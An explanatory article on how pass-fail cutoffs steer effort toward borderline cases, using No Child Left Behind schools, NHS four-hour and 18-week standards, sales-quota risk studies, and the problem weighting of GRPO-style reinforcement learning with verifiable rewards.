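# How pass-fail thresholds in rewards steer effort toward borderline cases

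## What pass-fail rewards are and where they are used

A pass-fail reward depends only on whether a result meets a fixed cutoff, not on how far above or below the cutoff it falls. Suppose a state rates a school by the number of students who score at least 60 out of 100 on a reading test. A student who improves from 20 to 58 over the year has learned a great deal but doesn't change the school's rating, while a student who improves from 58 to 61 gives the school one more pass.

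The cutoff is the score, time or condition that separates a pass from a fail. It is 60 points in this example, four hours in an English emergency department, and a correct final answer in a mathematics problem. A borderline case is a student, patient, hospital or problem whose result could plausibly fall on either side of the cutoff. The student at 58 is borderline, but the student at 20 and one who reliably scores 90 are not. The size of the borderline group depends partly on how much help a school can offer. A year of daily tutoring might bring a student at 45 within reach of a pass, but an hour a month probably would not.

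Researchers have asked whether such rewards pull effort toward borderline cases and away from others. Much of their evidence comes from American schools, English hospitals and the training of language models, and interpreting it requires knowing the rules in each setting.

### American schools under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 (NCLB) required every US state to hold its schools accountable through tests. According to *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007), each state tested reading and mathematics in grades three to eight (roughly ages eight to fourteen), chose its own score for "proficient", and set a schedule of targets for the share of proficient students in a school. A school that reached the target had made "adequate yearly progress". This kind of measure is a proficiency count, because it is based on the number or share of students who score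 at or above a set level.

The law therefore used two cutoffs, one for students and one for schools. A student counted as proficient if their score reached the proficiency level, and a school met its yearly target if a large enough share of its students were proficient. Every subgroup above a minimum size, defined by race, socio-economic status or special education, also had to reach the target. With a target of 40%, a subgroup of 50 students needed 20 who were proficient. A subgroup with 19 missed the target, however well the rest of the school did. An exception called "safe harbor" could spare a school that missed its target but had substantially raised its share of proficient students. This exception also counted only students who had reached the proficiency level.

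Schools that kept missing their targets faced increasing sanctions. They had to let students transfer to other public schools and pay for extra services, and by about the seventh year they could face "reconstitution", in which the authorities replace a school's staff or management. Many schools started below target, because states typically set the first target at the proficiency rate of a school about a fifth of the way up the state's ranking. The final target was 100% proficiency by 2013–14. Neal and Schanzenbach doubted that schools took it seriously, and pointed out that it gave schools no reason to help an eighth grader who read at a fifth-grade level in 2002, since that student would leave long before the deadline.

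Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996, and some of the best evidence comes from there. The district put elementary schools on probation mainly based on how many of their students read at or above the national norm. It also set a much lower cutoff for individual students. Those in grades three, six and eight who missed it had to attend summer school, and they repeated the grade if they failed again. A weak reader with no hope of reaching the national norm could still have a realistic chance of avoiding summer school.

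"Effort" in these schools means teaching time and attention. Neal and Schanzenbach define it as extra instruction, the work that principals and teachers do beyond the minimum a district can enforce. A typical example is a place in an after-school class.

By 2007 some states had waivers that let them use more continuous measures of student performance. In December 2015 Congress replaced NCLB with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the annual tests and state-set proficiency levels but dropped the 100% deadline and adequate yearly progress. The new law let states design their own ratings, which may give credit for students' growth as well as for proficiency, so a school's rating no longer had to depend almost entirely on the proficiency cutoff.

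### English hospitals and waiting times

The National Health Service (NHS) in England sets waiting-time standards for its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The first of two relevant standards covers accident and emergency departments (A&E). The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when staff admit the patient to a ward, transfer them to another hospital or send them home. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), the operational standard, which dates from 2010, is that this should happen within four hours for at least 95% of patients. A patient who leaves after three hours and fifty-nine minutes counts the same as one who leaves after ten minutes, and the standard does not measure whether staff made a good decision or a hasty one.

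The second standard, which dates from 2012, covers planned treatment, such as a hip replacement. At the end of each month, every trust counts the people still on its waiting list, and at least 92% of them should have waited less than 18 weeks since a doctor referred them (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023, *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*).

Each standard has a time limit for patients (four hours or 18 weeks) and a minimum percentage of patients who must be within that limit for the hospital to pass (95% or 92%, respectively). For example, a trust with 10,000 people on its list, 850 of whom have waited more than 18 weeks, has 91.5% within the limit and fails. If it treats 55 of those 850 and the rest of the list stays the same, it reaches 92% and passes. The percentage would be the same whether those 55 people had waited 19 weeks or 51.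 Because the hospital also has a cutoff, a whole trust can be a borderline case, and one at 91.5% is much closer to passing than one at 60%.

NHS England, which runs the service, chose 92% of patients as a more realistic target than 100%. The official reason, according to Quinn and colleagues, is that there will always be good reasons why some patients cannot start treatment within 18 weeks.

The standards also differ in how they count patients who are already late. A patient who spends more than four hours in the emergency department permanently counts as a fail. On the 18-week list, a late patient counts against the trust at the end of every month until treatment starts or the patient leaves the list for another reason, so treating someone at week 30 still improves the figures.

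At first, trusts that missed the 92% standard risked fines of up to 2.5% of their healthcare income. The NHS formally dropped these fines in 2017/18 because it believed they were hindering efforts to clear backlogs. Throughout, trusts that missed the standard also faced closer supervision and a possible lower rating from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals.

Both standards are still officially in place in 2026, and the country is far from meeting either. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, a press release from September 2026, notes that the 95% figure is still in the NHS constitution and that hospitals last met it in 2013–14. Trusts now work toward lower, temporary targets. Planning guidance set the targets for March 2026, and Charlotte Wickens summarized it for the King's Fund, a health think tank. NHS England's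 *Medium Term Planning Framework* (2025) sets later targets. NHS England reports the results in its *Integrated performance report* (2026) and, for the summer, in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026).

| | Emergency department | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for each patient | 4 hours | 18 weeks |
| Share in the full standard | 95% | 92% |
| National target for March 2026 | 78% | 65% |
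| Result in March 2026 | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| Target for 2026/27 | 82% at every trust by March 2027 | 70% nationally |
| Target for 2028/29 | 85% on average over the year | 92% |
| Latest result | about 75% (June to August 2026) | 65.4% (July 2026) |

Alongside the 70% figure, each trust must improve by 7% or reach 65%, whichever is greater. This gives a trust far below the full 92% standard a nearer target that it can hope to reach.

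In hospitals, effort means staff attention in a broad sense, including decisions about which patient a doctor sees next, who gets a free bed, and how managers fill operating theatre slots.

### Language models trained on right-or-wrong answers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model trains on its own answers, which an automatic checker marks right or wrong. Developers use RLVR mainly where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and computer code, and it is now a routine part of training models to reason.

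Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. At each training step they drew 16 mathematics problems, and the model wrote 16 separate answers, called rollouts, to each. Because the model picks its words partly at random, some rollouts for a problem may be right and others wrong. A checker gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so a rollout with a sound method and a slip in the last line earned the same mark for correctness as one that was wrong throughout. The researchers also gave smaller rewards for the format and language of the answer.

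If 4 of the 16 rollouts solve a problem, its pass rate, the probability that the current model solves it in one rollout, is about 0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the 4 right answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. Bae and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does this by scoring each rollout against the others for the same problem. A group whose 16 rollouts are all right or all wrong is called a zero-variance group. Every rollout's reward then equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

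A borderline case in this setting is a problem that the model sometimes solves. There is no second cutoff, like the 92%, for the pass rate itself. Training pushes the average reward up, so a rise in a problem's pass rate from 0.25 to 0.5 counts in full even though neither figure is a cutoff.

Effort here is the size of the update, meaning how far a given problem moves the model. It resembles a teacher's time only loosely. A teacher who gives an hour to one student has an hour less for the others, and usually knows it. The algorithm in this example runs 16 rollouts on every problem but learns more from some than from others, so the model can end up learning nothing from the hardest problems without anyone deciding to neglect them.

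### Why designers use cutoffs

Cutoffs discard a lot of information about how well or badly someone did, but they are popular partly because some goals are minimum standards. The NHS constitution gives patients a right to certain services within a maximum waiting time. An average cannot express that right, because a hospital with a mean wait of ten weeks may still keep some people waiting for a year. NCLB had a similar moral appeal. Its supporters wanted to end what they called the "soft bigotry of low expectations", and setting a single level for every child in a state makes it clear that schools owe the same to all of them.

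Cutoffs are also easy to explain. Readers need no statistical training to understand "three in four patients left within four hours." Chicago published the share of students in each school at or above the national norm, and principals and teachers knew that local newspapers would print it.

Pass-fail results are also easier to measure. An emergency department needs only two time stamps for each patient. Schools need a test, but counting passes requires less of that test than measuring every student's progress would. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that it is hard to put different versions of a test on one scale that is accurate at every level of ability. To count proficient students, the scale has to be accurate mainly around the cutoff.

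The alternatives also have problems. In early 2020, Britain was debating whether to replace the four-hour target. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, had hinted that it would be dropped, and an NHS review had proposed several measures in its place, including the mean wait across all patients and the time to treatment for severe conditions. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economics research institute, found little evidence on what the right average wait would be. It also warned that staff often do not know a patient's diagnosis on arrival, so a target tied to diagnosis could miss the patients who need fast treatment, and might tempt hospitals to alter what they record. A time limit that applies to every patient avoids both problems with diagnosis-based targets.

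The case for a cutoff in model training is mostly practical. Bae and colleagues' set-up produces 256 rollouts at every step, and a program can compare each final answer with a stored one almost instantly. Partial credit for good reasoning would need a human or machine judge, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

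## Why a cutoff makes borderline cases worth the most

Suppose an extra lesson raises any student's expected score by the same few points. A school judged on its average score would gain equally whichever student got the lesson. Under a pass-fail reward, the school gains only if the lesson turns a fail into a pass, and the chance of that varies greatly from student to student. Neal and Schanzenbach built a mathematical model of a school around this fact. Its main prediction is that extra teaching goes to students within reach of the cutoff.

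### The model

In the model, a student's test score is a sum:

score = ability + extra teaching + noise

Ability is the student's level at the start of the year, in test points. It reflects what schools and parents have already done, so it is not a fixed talent. Extra teaching is the number of points that additional lessons add. Noise is luck on the day of the test, such as a reading passage on a familiar subject, and small effects are more common than large ones. The student's expected score is ability plus extra teaching.

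Neal and Schanzenbach assume that a school faces a penalty based on how many students fail, and that each additional failure adds more to the penalty than the one before. Extra teaching has a fixed cost per point. The school chooses how much extra teaching to give each student to minimize the sum of the penalty and the teaching cost.

Now consider one more point of teaching for one student. It changes the result only if the student would otherwise have missed the cutoff by less than a point. The probability of such a near miss is roughly the noise density at the cutoff, written f below. It is high when the student's expected score is close to the cutoff and low when only extreme luck could bring the score there. If the marginal penalty is what one additional failure costs the school, the extra point is worth adding when

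marginal penalty × f(cutoff − expected score) > cost of one point

The school stops teaching a student when further points no longer meet this condition.

The condition doesn't include the value of what the student learns. In *Aiming for Efficiency Rather than Proficiency*, Neal (2010) says economists would prefer that a school add instruction for each student until another dollar's worth brings society an expected benefit of one dollar. That benefit includes the student's later earnings and health. By this standard, a weak reader may have a lot to gain from extra instruction even if it wouldn't increase the school's number of passes.

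### A worked example

Suppose the cutoff is 60 and the noise in scores follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, so that a student scores within 10 points of the expected score about two-thirds of the time. One lesson adds 5 points to the expected score. The middle column of the table shows how much the lesson raises the probability of passing, and the right-hand column shows the same for a noisier test with an SD of 20.

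| Expected score before the lesson | Rise in pass probability, SD 10 | Rise in pass probability, SD 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 58 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

With a standard deviation of 10, the lesson raises the chance of passing from 42% to 62% for the student at 58, and from about 0.1% to 0.6% for the student at 30. Both students learn the same amount, but the lesson is worth about 40 times as much to the school when it goes to the student at 58.

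On the noisier test, the lesson at 58 is worth only about two and a half times as much as the lesson at 30. Luck can now change the result for many more students, so more of them count as borderline. The peak incentive to teach any one of them is also weaker, because luck decides more of the result. *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments* (Bertola, 2024), a theoretical study of people preparing for tests, finds that with normally distributed noise, a slightly more precise test strengthens the incentive for someone within one SD of the cutoff and weakens it for someone further away.

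With very little noise, almost all the benefit goes to borderline cases. If the SD were 1 point, a lesson would raise the chance of passing from 2% to almost 100% for the student at 58 and barely change it for the student at 50. An emergency department is closer to this case than a school is, because staff know how long each patient has waited and, by three and a half hours, have a fairly good idea of which patients could still leave within four.

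### Who gets the extra teaching

The table covers one lesson at a time, but a school can give a student several. Suppose the school is willing to give up to eight lessons to avoid one more failure. A single lesson is then worth giving if it raises the pass probability by at least one-eighth, or 0.125. On the test with an SD of 10, the first lesson meets this threshold for the students at 50 and 58.

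For a student at 40, the first lesson is not worthwhile on its own, since it raises the pass probability by only 0.04. But it brings the student closer to the range where lessons are worth more. Six lessons would raise the expected score to 70 and the pass probability by 0.82, at a cost equivalent to 0.75 of a failure, so the whole course is worthwhile. Bertola shows that this difficulty is common with pass-fail rewards. A low and a high level of effort can each be better than any nearby level, and only comparing the two directly shows which is better.

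Seven lessons would raise the pass probability of a student at 35 by 0.84 but cost 0.875, so the school gives that student none. The student at 40 gets six lessons, the student at 58 gets two, and the student at 75 gets none. Among students who get help, the weakest get the most, but slightly weaker students get nothing. The school raises everyone it helps to an expected score of about 70, well above the cutoff, so that bad luck is less likely to make them fail.

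Neal and Schanzenbach also prove that the students without extra help must be at the top or bottom of the ability range. Suppose a school raises students at 45 and 62 to an expected 70 but skips one at 58. It could instead raise the student at 45 to 58 and the student at 58 to 70, with the same amount of teaching and the same expected number of passes. But the school would then be stopping work with a student at 58, where the next lesson is worth most. It could do better by continuing, so the original plan was not the best one.

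The sharp lower limit on who gets help depends on the model's simplicity. Neal and Schanzenbach note that it may disappear if teachers are unsure how able each student is. The prediction that the weakest of the helped students get the most help also assumes that each point takes the same effort to teach. If each further lesson for the same student takes more effort, or teaches less because the child is tired, a long course of lessons may stop being worthwhile, and the largest share of help can then shift toward students who start closer to the cutoff.

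In this model, the student at 35 neither gains nor loses from the reward, because ordinary teaching continues as before. To predict harm, we must also assume that the school has a fixed number of hours, so that a lesson for one student takes time from another.

### Raising the cutoff

In the model, a higher cutoff can leave weak students with less help. If the cutoff rises from 60 to 70 and nothing else changes, the range of students who get help moves from roughly 37–70 to 47–80. The student at 40 goes from six lessons to none, while the student at 75 goes from none to one.

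But a higher cutoff also gives the school more reason to prevent each failure, because more students start out failing and the model assumes that each further failure hurts more than the last. Suppose avoiding a failure is now worth ten lessons instead of eight. It is then worth helping the student at 40 again, this time with eight lessons. Neal and Schanzenbach therefore conclude that a higher cutoff can help the strongest students but not hurt them, while the weakest may gain or lose depending on how steeply the penalty rises.

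So far we have assumed that a lesson adds the same number of points for every student. Economists more often assume that teaching works better on students who already know more. If a lesson added only 3 points for the student at 40, reaching 70 would take ten lessons, which is more lessons than a pass is worth to the school in the original example. The school would then neglect low-scoring students up to a higher score than before.

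A common cutoff can also affect where teachers work. Teachers whose students start far behind have to work harder for the same rating, which gives them a reason to move to a school with stronger students. Neal and Schanzenbach cite research on North Carolina by Clotfelter and colleagues (2004), who found that schools with many low-achieving students kept fewer of their teachers after the state introduced an accountability system. That system combined proficiency levels with measures of student progress, so the cutoff may not have been the only cause.

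Even without a cutoff, some students may get no extra help. Neal and Schanzenbach analyzed a reward in which every point of every student's score counts equally. The school stops giving extra help once the effort needed to gain another point outweighs the penalty it would avoid, and it may not have reached every student by then. But the reward no longer determines which students are left out. If raising one student's score by two points takes more effort than raising two students' scores by one point each, the school has a reason to spread its help, and a strong enough penalty can lead it to help everyone.

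### When students choose their own effort

The same reasoning applies to students deciding how hard to work. Becker and Rosen (1992), in *The learning effect of assessment and evaluation in high school*, considered tests with high stakes for students and saw a similar problem in judging a diverse group by one standard. In a phrase that Neal and Schanzenbach quote, such tests draw effort from everyone only if "students compete in contests they have a chance to win". Their effort must also affect the outcome, since a student who is certain to pass has no more reason to study than one who is certain to fail. One remedy is to handicap the contest, as Neal does for teachers with pay for percentile, which compares students with others who started at the same level.

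How hard a test is to pass depends on the range of topics it could cover as well as the cutoff score. Edward Lazear, an economist whose 2006 work Neal and Schanzenbach discuss, argued that students who find learning hard may give up if that range is too wide. A narrower, more predictable test can give them a realistic chance of passing and so lead them to work harder.

In Bertola's model, students can take a middle course between trying hard and giving up. Each further improvement is harder than the last, so a little preparation is easy and everyone does some. Some students then aim above the cutoff because they fear failing through bad luck. Others prepare only a little, aim below the cutoff and hope to pass through good luck. If the assessor raises the cutoff, a student can switch from aiming above it to aiming below it, and their effort drops sharply.

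In this model, few students aim for the cutoff itself, so the distribution of performance should dip around it. Bertola found such a dip in the results of a standard exam that about half the candidates passed. This fits the model, although we can't tell from results alone what each candidate was aiming for.

*When Student Incentives Don't Work* provides more direct evidence from a field experiment in Malawi, where a standard merit scholarship lowered test scores and motivation, especially among the students least likely to win it. Becker and Rosen's argument explains why a prize might have no effect on such students, but not why it would make them do worse. The experiment also included a "relative" scholarship, which had no detectable effect on scores, so removing the discouragement was apparently not enough to make students learn more.

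### Gambling below the cutoff

People can respond to a cutoff by changing how much risk they take as well as how hard they work. *Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests* examines how much risk salespeople choose to take. With the same effort, a salesperson might look after a few existing customers, which is fairly safe, or try to win larger customers from competitors, which could bring in a lot of sales or almost none.

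Suppose a bonus requires 60 sales, and a salesperson expects 50 with either a safe approach or a risky one. The standard deviation is 5 sales for the safe approach and 15 for the risky one. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of a bonus is about 2% with the safe approach and 25% with the risky one. For a colleague who expects 70 sales, the chances are about 98% and 75%. A wider spread helps people who expect to fall short because they need an unusually good result to reach the cutoff, and they miss the bonus whether they fall short by a little or a lot.

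Neither salesperson needs to like or dislike risk for this to happen. The paper argues that the jump in pay can make a gamble attractive even to someone who is usually cautious, and a safe choice attractive to someone who usually likes risk. Two of its tests were experiments in which the researchers varied the quota and asked people to choose between groups of customers with the same average sales but different spreads. Most people chose as the theory predicted.

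Biologists had found a similar pattern in animals. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) traces the idea to a model by Stephens of a small bird in winter, which needs a minimum amount of energy to survive the night. If the bird is just above the minimum, it should feed where the supply is steady. If it is heading for less, it should feed where the supply is unpredictable, because it will die on a steady supply but might survive on a varying one. An early experiment, described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, offered yellow-eyed juncos (a small songbird) two feeders with the same average number of seeds, one constant and one varying. The birds preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the varying one when they were short of it.

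De Courson and colleagues also describe laboratory games in which people needed a minimum number of points to earn money. Players tended to take more risks below the minimum and fewer above it. Evidence from everyday life is less clear. In the researchers' survey of 472 adults in France and Britain, willingness to gamble first fell and then rose as people felt less financially secure, as the theory predicts. That pattern did not appear when the researchers measured resources by income and unavoidable costs. Basic needs are also a much vaguer cutoff than a sales quota.

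The incentive to gamble fades for salespeople who are very far behind. One who expects 10 sales has practically no chance of reaching 60 with either approach. Closer to the quota, gambling can benefit the salesperson even if it lowers average sales. For the salesperson who expects 50, a risky approach that cut expected sales to 45 would still raise the chance of a bonus from about 2% to 16%. The employer would lose five sales on average and get a less predictable result.

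### What would weaken the prediction

In the model, a school can direct a lesson at one student, but much teaching reaches a whole class. If one lesson raised all five students in the table by 5 points, the school could expect about 0.4 more passes, and the student at 30 would learn as much as the one at 58. The cutoff might still influence which topics the teacher covers and how fast. But the prediction fits ordinary lessons much less well than tutoring and after-school classes, where the school has to choose who attends.

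A student at 30 can't reach the cutoff this year, but a school that can add 10 points a year could get the student there in three. The school has a reason to start early if the student is likely to stay and the staff plan that far ahead. Neal thought the NCLB waivers might reduce the neglect of weak students by rewarding growth toward proficiency.

A longer deadline can also discourage people who have fallen behind. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (2016) reports a field experiment at a Swedish retail chain that replaced monthly sales quotas with daily ones. Sales rose, mainly because weaker salespeople stopped giving up toward the end of the month. But stronger salespeople gave up more often in the earlier days of the month than they had under the monthly quota.

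The penalty may also be less smooth than the model assumes. Under NCLB, one more pass mattered most to a school close to its yearly target. A school certain to meet or certain to miss its target had much less reason to single out borderline students. The pressure to single them out should therefore vary even between schools with the same kinds of students.

Many teachers also care about student learning even when it doesn't affect the school's rating. Suppose staff value 5 points of progress by any student at one-twentieth of an avoided failure. In the example with an SD of 10, a lesson is then worth about 0.25 avoided failures for the student at 58 and 0.055 for the student at 30, so the ratio between the two falls from about 40 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. If staff valued that progress more than the time and effort a lesson takes, they would give every student extra help, even without a reward.

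Finally, staff can concentrate on borderline students only if they know who those students are. A teacher's uncertainty about a student acts like extra noise in the test. If the test has an SD of 10 and the teacher's estimate of a student's expected score has an independent error with an SD of about 17, the combined SD is 20 (the square root of 10² + 17²). From the teacher's point of view, lessons then have the values in the table's right-hand column, and the case for concentrating on a few students is much weaker. Practice tests and detailed records can help a teacher see what each student needs, but they also make it easier to pick out the students near the cutoff.

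## How right-or-wrong rewards weight problems in model training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard algorithms apply one rule to every problem. That rule changes the model most on problems it solves about half the time, and hardly at all on problems it almost always or almost never solves. The focus on borderline problems follows from the rule, so nobody has to identify them or decide to favor them, as a school would with borderline students.

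### The weight on a single problem

A natural unit for a model's skill at a problem with pass rate p is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities, and training works by changing these scores. Raising a candidate's score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7, whatever they were before. On the log-odds scale, a pass rate of 0.5 is 0, 0.1 is −2.2 and 0.01 is −4.6. Treating a whole answer as one choice between right and wrong is a simplification, but it gives the main result in a few lines.

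The same gain in skill raises the pass rate, p, by different amounts depending on where p starts. An extra 0.1 in log-odds adds 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 0.1 of a point at p = 0.01. For small gains, the rise per unit of log-odds is p(1 − p). In Neal and Schanzenbach's model of a school, the value of extra teaching similarly depended on how likely a near miss was. Their formula would also give p(1 − p) if luck in test scores followed a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal.

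REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts the model after each rollout to make that answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, only right answers have any effect. On a hard problem, each right answer changes the model a lot, but right answers are rare. On an easy problem they are common, but each one changes little. In log-odds, a right answer raises skill by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and it occurs with probability p, so the average update is proportional to

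p × (1 − p)

This factor is the problem weight. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends.

Newer algorithms also learn from wrong answers. They subtract the group's average reward, which is about p in a large group, from each answer's reward. The result, called the answer's advantage, is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. The average update is then p × (1 − p)² from the right answers plus (1 − p) × p² from the wrong ones, which again equals p(1 − p). Subtracting the average makes the updates less erratic without changing how they compare across problems.

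Bae and colleagues derived the same quantity in a different way. They considered the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and claim to prove that it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The formula works better as an approximation for strong penalties than as a strict minimum, because with β = 1 and p = 0.9 the distance is about 0.035, which is less than the supposed minimum of 0.045.

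### What GRPO changes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the weight changes from p(1 − p) to its square root.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, proved that this holds for a whole network and not just for a single skill number. In a large group, a share p of the answers are right, and each has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The remaining share, 1 − p, are wrong, and each has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying each share by the size of its advantage gives the total push from each side:

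right answers: p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p))

wrong answers: (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

The push toward right answers is exactly as strong as the push away from wrong ones, so the common factor can go in front:

update = √(p(1 − p)) × (average direction of right answers − average direction of wrong answers)

The bracket gives the direction of the change, and the factor in front is the problem weight.

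A group of 16 rollouts with 4 right answers shows the same balance. The standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages total about 6.9 for the right answers and −6.9 for the wrong ones. Dividing 6.9 by the 16 rollouts gives 0.43, which matches the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this match is exact for mixed groups of any size. Their proof covers the first update on a fresh batch, before GRPO's limits on large changes take effect.

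In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and a separate adjustment for answer length. For this variant, Li and colleagues' decomposition gives a weight of p(1 − p), the same as for REINFORCE.

| Pass rate p | Weight in REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO, p(1 − p) | Weight in GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | Chance of a zero-variance group with 8 rollouts |
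|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% |

### Groups with nothing to compare

The last column of the table gives the chance of a zero-variance group, which provides no learning signal under GRPO or Dr. GRPO. For a group of size G, this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, the chance that every rollout is right plus the chance that every rollout is wrong.

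The GRPO weights in the table assume very large groups, and small groups give hard problems less weight. Averaged over all possible groups of 8, GRPO's weight is about 0.46 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at p = 0.1 and 0.026 at p = 0.01. A problem at p = 0.5 therefore gets about 18 times the update of one at p = 0.01, compared with 5 times in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot fully compensate for rare successes, because a group of 8 with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.33. The division can therefore at most triple the update, whereas the large-group formula would multiply it by ten at p = 0.01.

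When GRPO uses small groups, most of the shortfall on very hard problems comes from zero-variance groups, which produce no update. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 produces a mixed group only about once in 13 tries, but the resulting update is about 70% as large as that of a typical mixed group at a pass rate of 0.5.

Larger groups help, but they require many more rollouts when p is low. Bay and Yearick calculated that 8 rollouts produce 93% of the large-group update at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. Reaching 95% would take 11 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05.

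Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, gives an estimate of how common zero-variance groups would be in practice. With groups of 8 attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal on average, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none. The model had failed 4.0% of the problems every time and solved 7.2% every time.

A run of identical results does not prove that a model has mastered a problem or that it cannot solve it. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model answer each of 7,500 math training problems 128 times. The model solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. On a problem with one failure in 128, all 16 answers in a group would be correct about 88% of the time, so training rarely samples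 the mistakes the model still makes.

### Two meanings of "difficulty bias"

Liu and colleagues wrote that dividing by the standard deviation gives higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard, and they introduced the term "question-level difficulty bias" for this effect. *DisCO* uses almost the same term for the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives such questions too little weight. Both descriptions are correct, but they compare GRPO with different baselines.

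*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, illustrates Liu and colleagues' point with a group of eight answers, only one of which is right. Without division by the standard deviation, the right answer has an advantage of 0.875 and the problem has a weight of 0.11. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, triples these to 2.65 and 0.33. In a group split 4–4, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles the weight, from 0.25 to 0.5. The division raises the lopsided group's weight by a larger factor, but that group still gets the smaller update.

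Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate two factors that determine how much weight GRPO gives a problem. GRPO takes the gradient of the pass rate p, which is the direction in which p rises fastest, and multiplies it by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This multiplier is largest for very easy and very hard problems. But for 0/1 rewards, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks faster than the multiplier grows as p approaches 0 or 1, so the product of the two factors shrinks as well. Liu and colleagues describe the multiplier, and Li and colleagues describe the product.

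The weighting can also be understood through what each algorithm maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derived this quantity from the updates. REINFORCE raises the average pass rate. GRPO, in large groups, raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a stretched version of the pass rate p. Davis and Recht add that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would raise the average log-odds.

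| Division | Quantity maximized | Value of a small gain in pass rate | Problem weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO) | p | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| By the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) |
| By the variance | log-odds | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1 |

Liu and colleagues' baseline is the first row of this table, Li and colleagues' is the last, and GRPO lies halfway between them. On the arcsine scale, a rise in pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts about four times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, so GRPO gives more weight to progress on hard problems. But adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a pass rate of 0.01 very little, so even on the arcsine scale it counts about five times as much at a pass rate of 0.5 as at 0.01. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, point out that when skill is measured on the arcsine scale, GRPO weights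 problems almost equally, except near the two ends, where zero-variance groups dominate.

The right baseline depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is the highest average score on the training problems, the neutral choice is the gradient of the average pass rate, which GRPO departs from. Equal weights are a better standard if the aim is steady progress on every problem. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the rescaled objectives to the plain pass rate. They also note that a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum with all of them, solving every problem every time. Real training stops well before that point, so the choice of objective still matters.

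### Dropping the division makes the weights less equal

Li and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO "mitigates" the imbalance across problems without eliminating it, but measured against their own baseline of equal weights, it makes the imbalance worse. Under GRPO, a problem at p = 0.5 has 1.67 times the weight of a problem at p = 0.1 (0.5 against 0.3). Under Dr. GRPO, the ratio is 2.78 (0.25 against 0.09). When the second problem is at p = 0.01, the ratio rises from about 5 under GRPO to about 25 under Dr. GRPO.

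The remark may come from how the two curves look on a graph. The curve for p(1 − p) is half as high, so it looks flatter. But the overall height matters little compared with the relative weights of different problems, because developers can offset a lower curve with a higher learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

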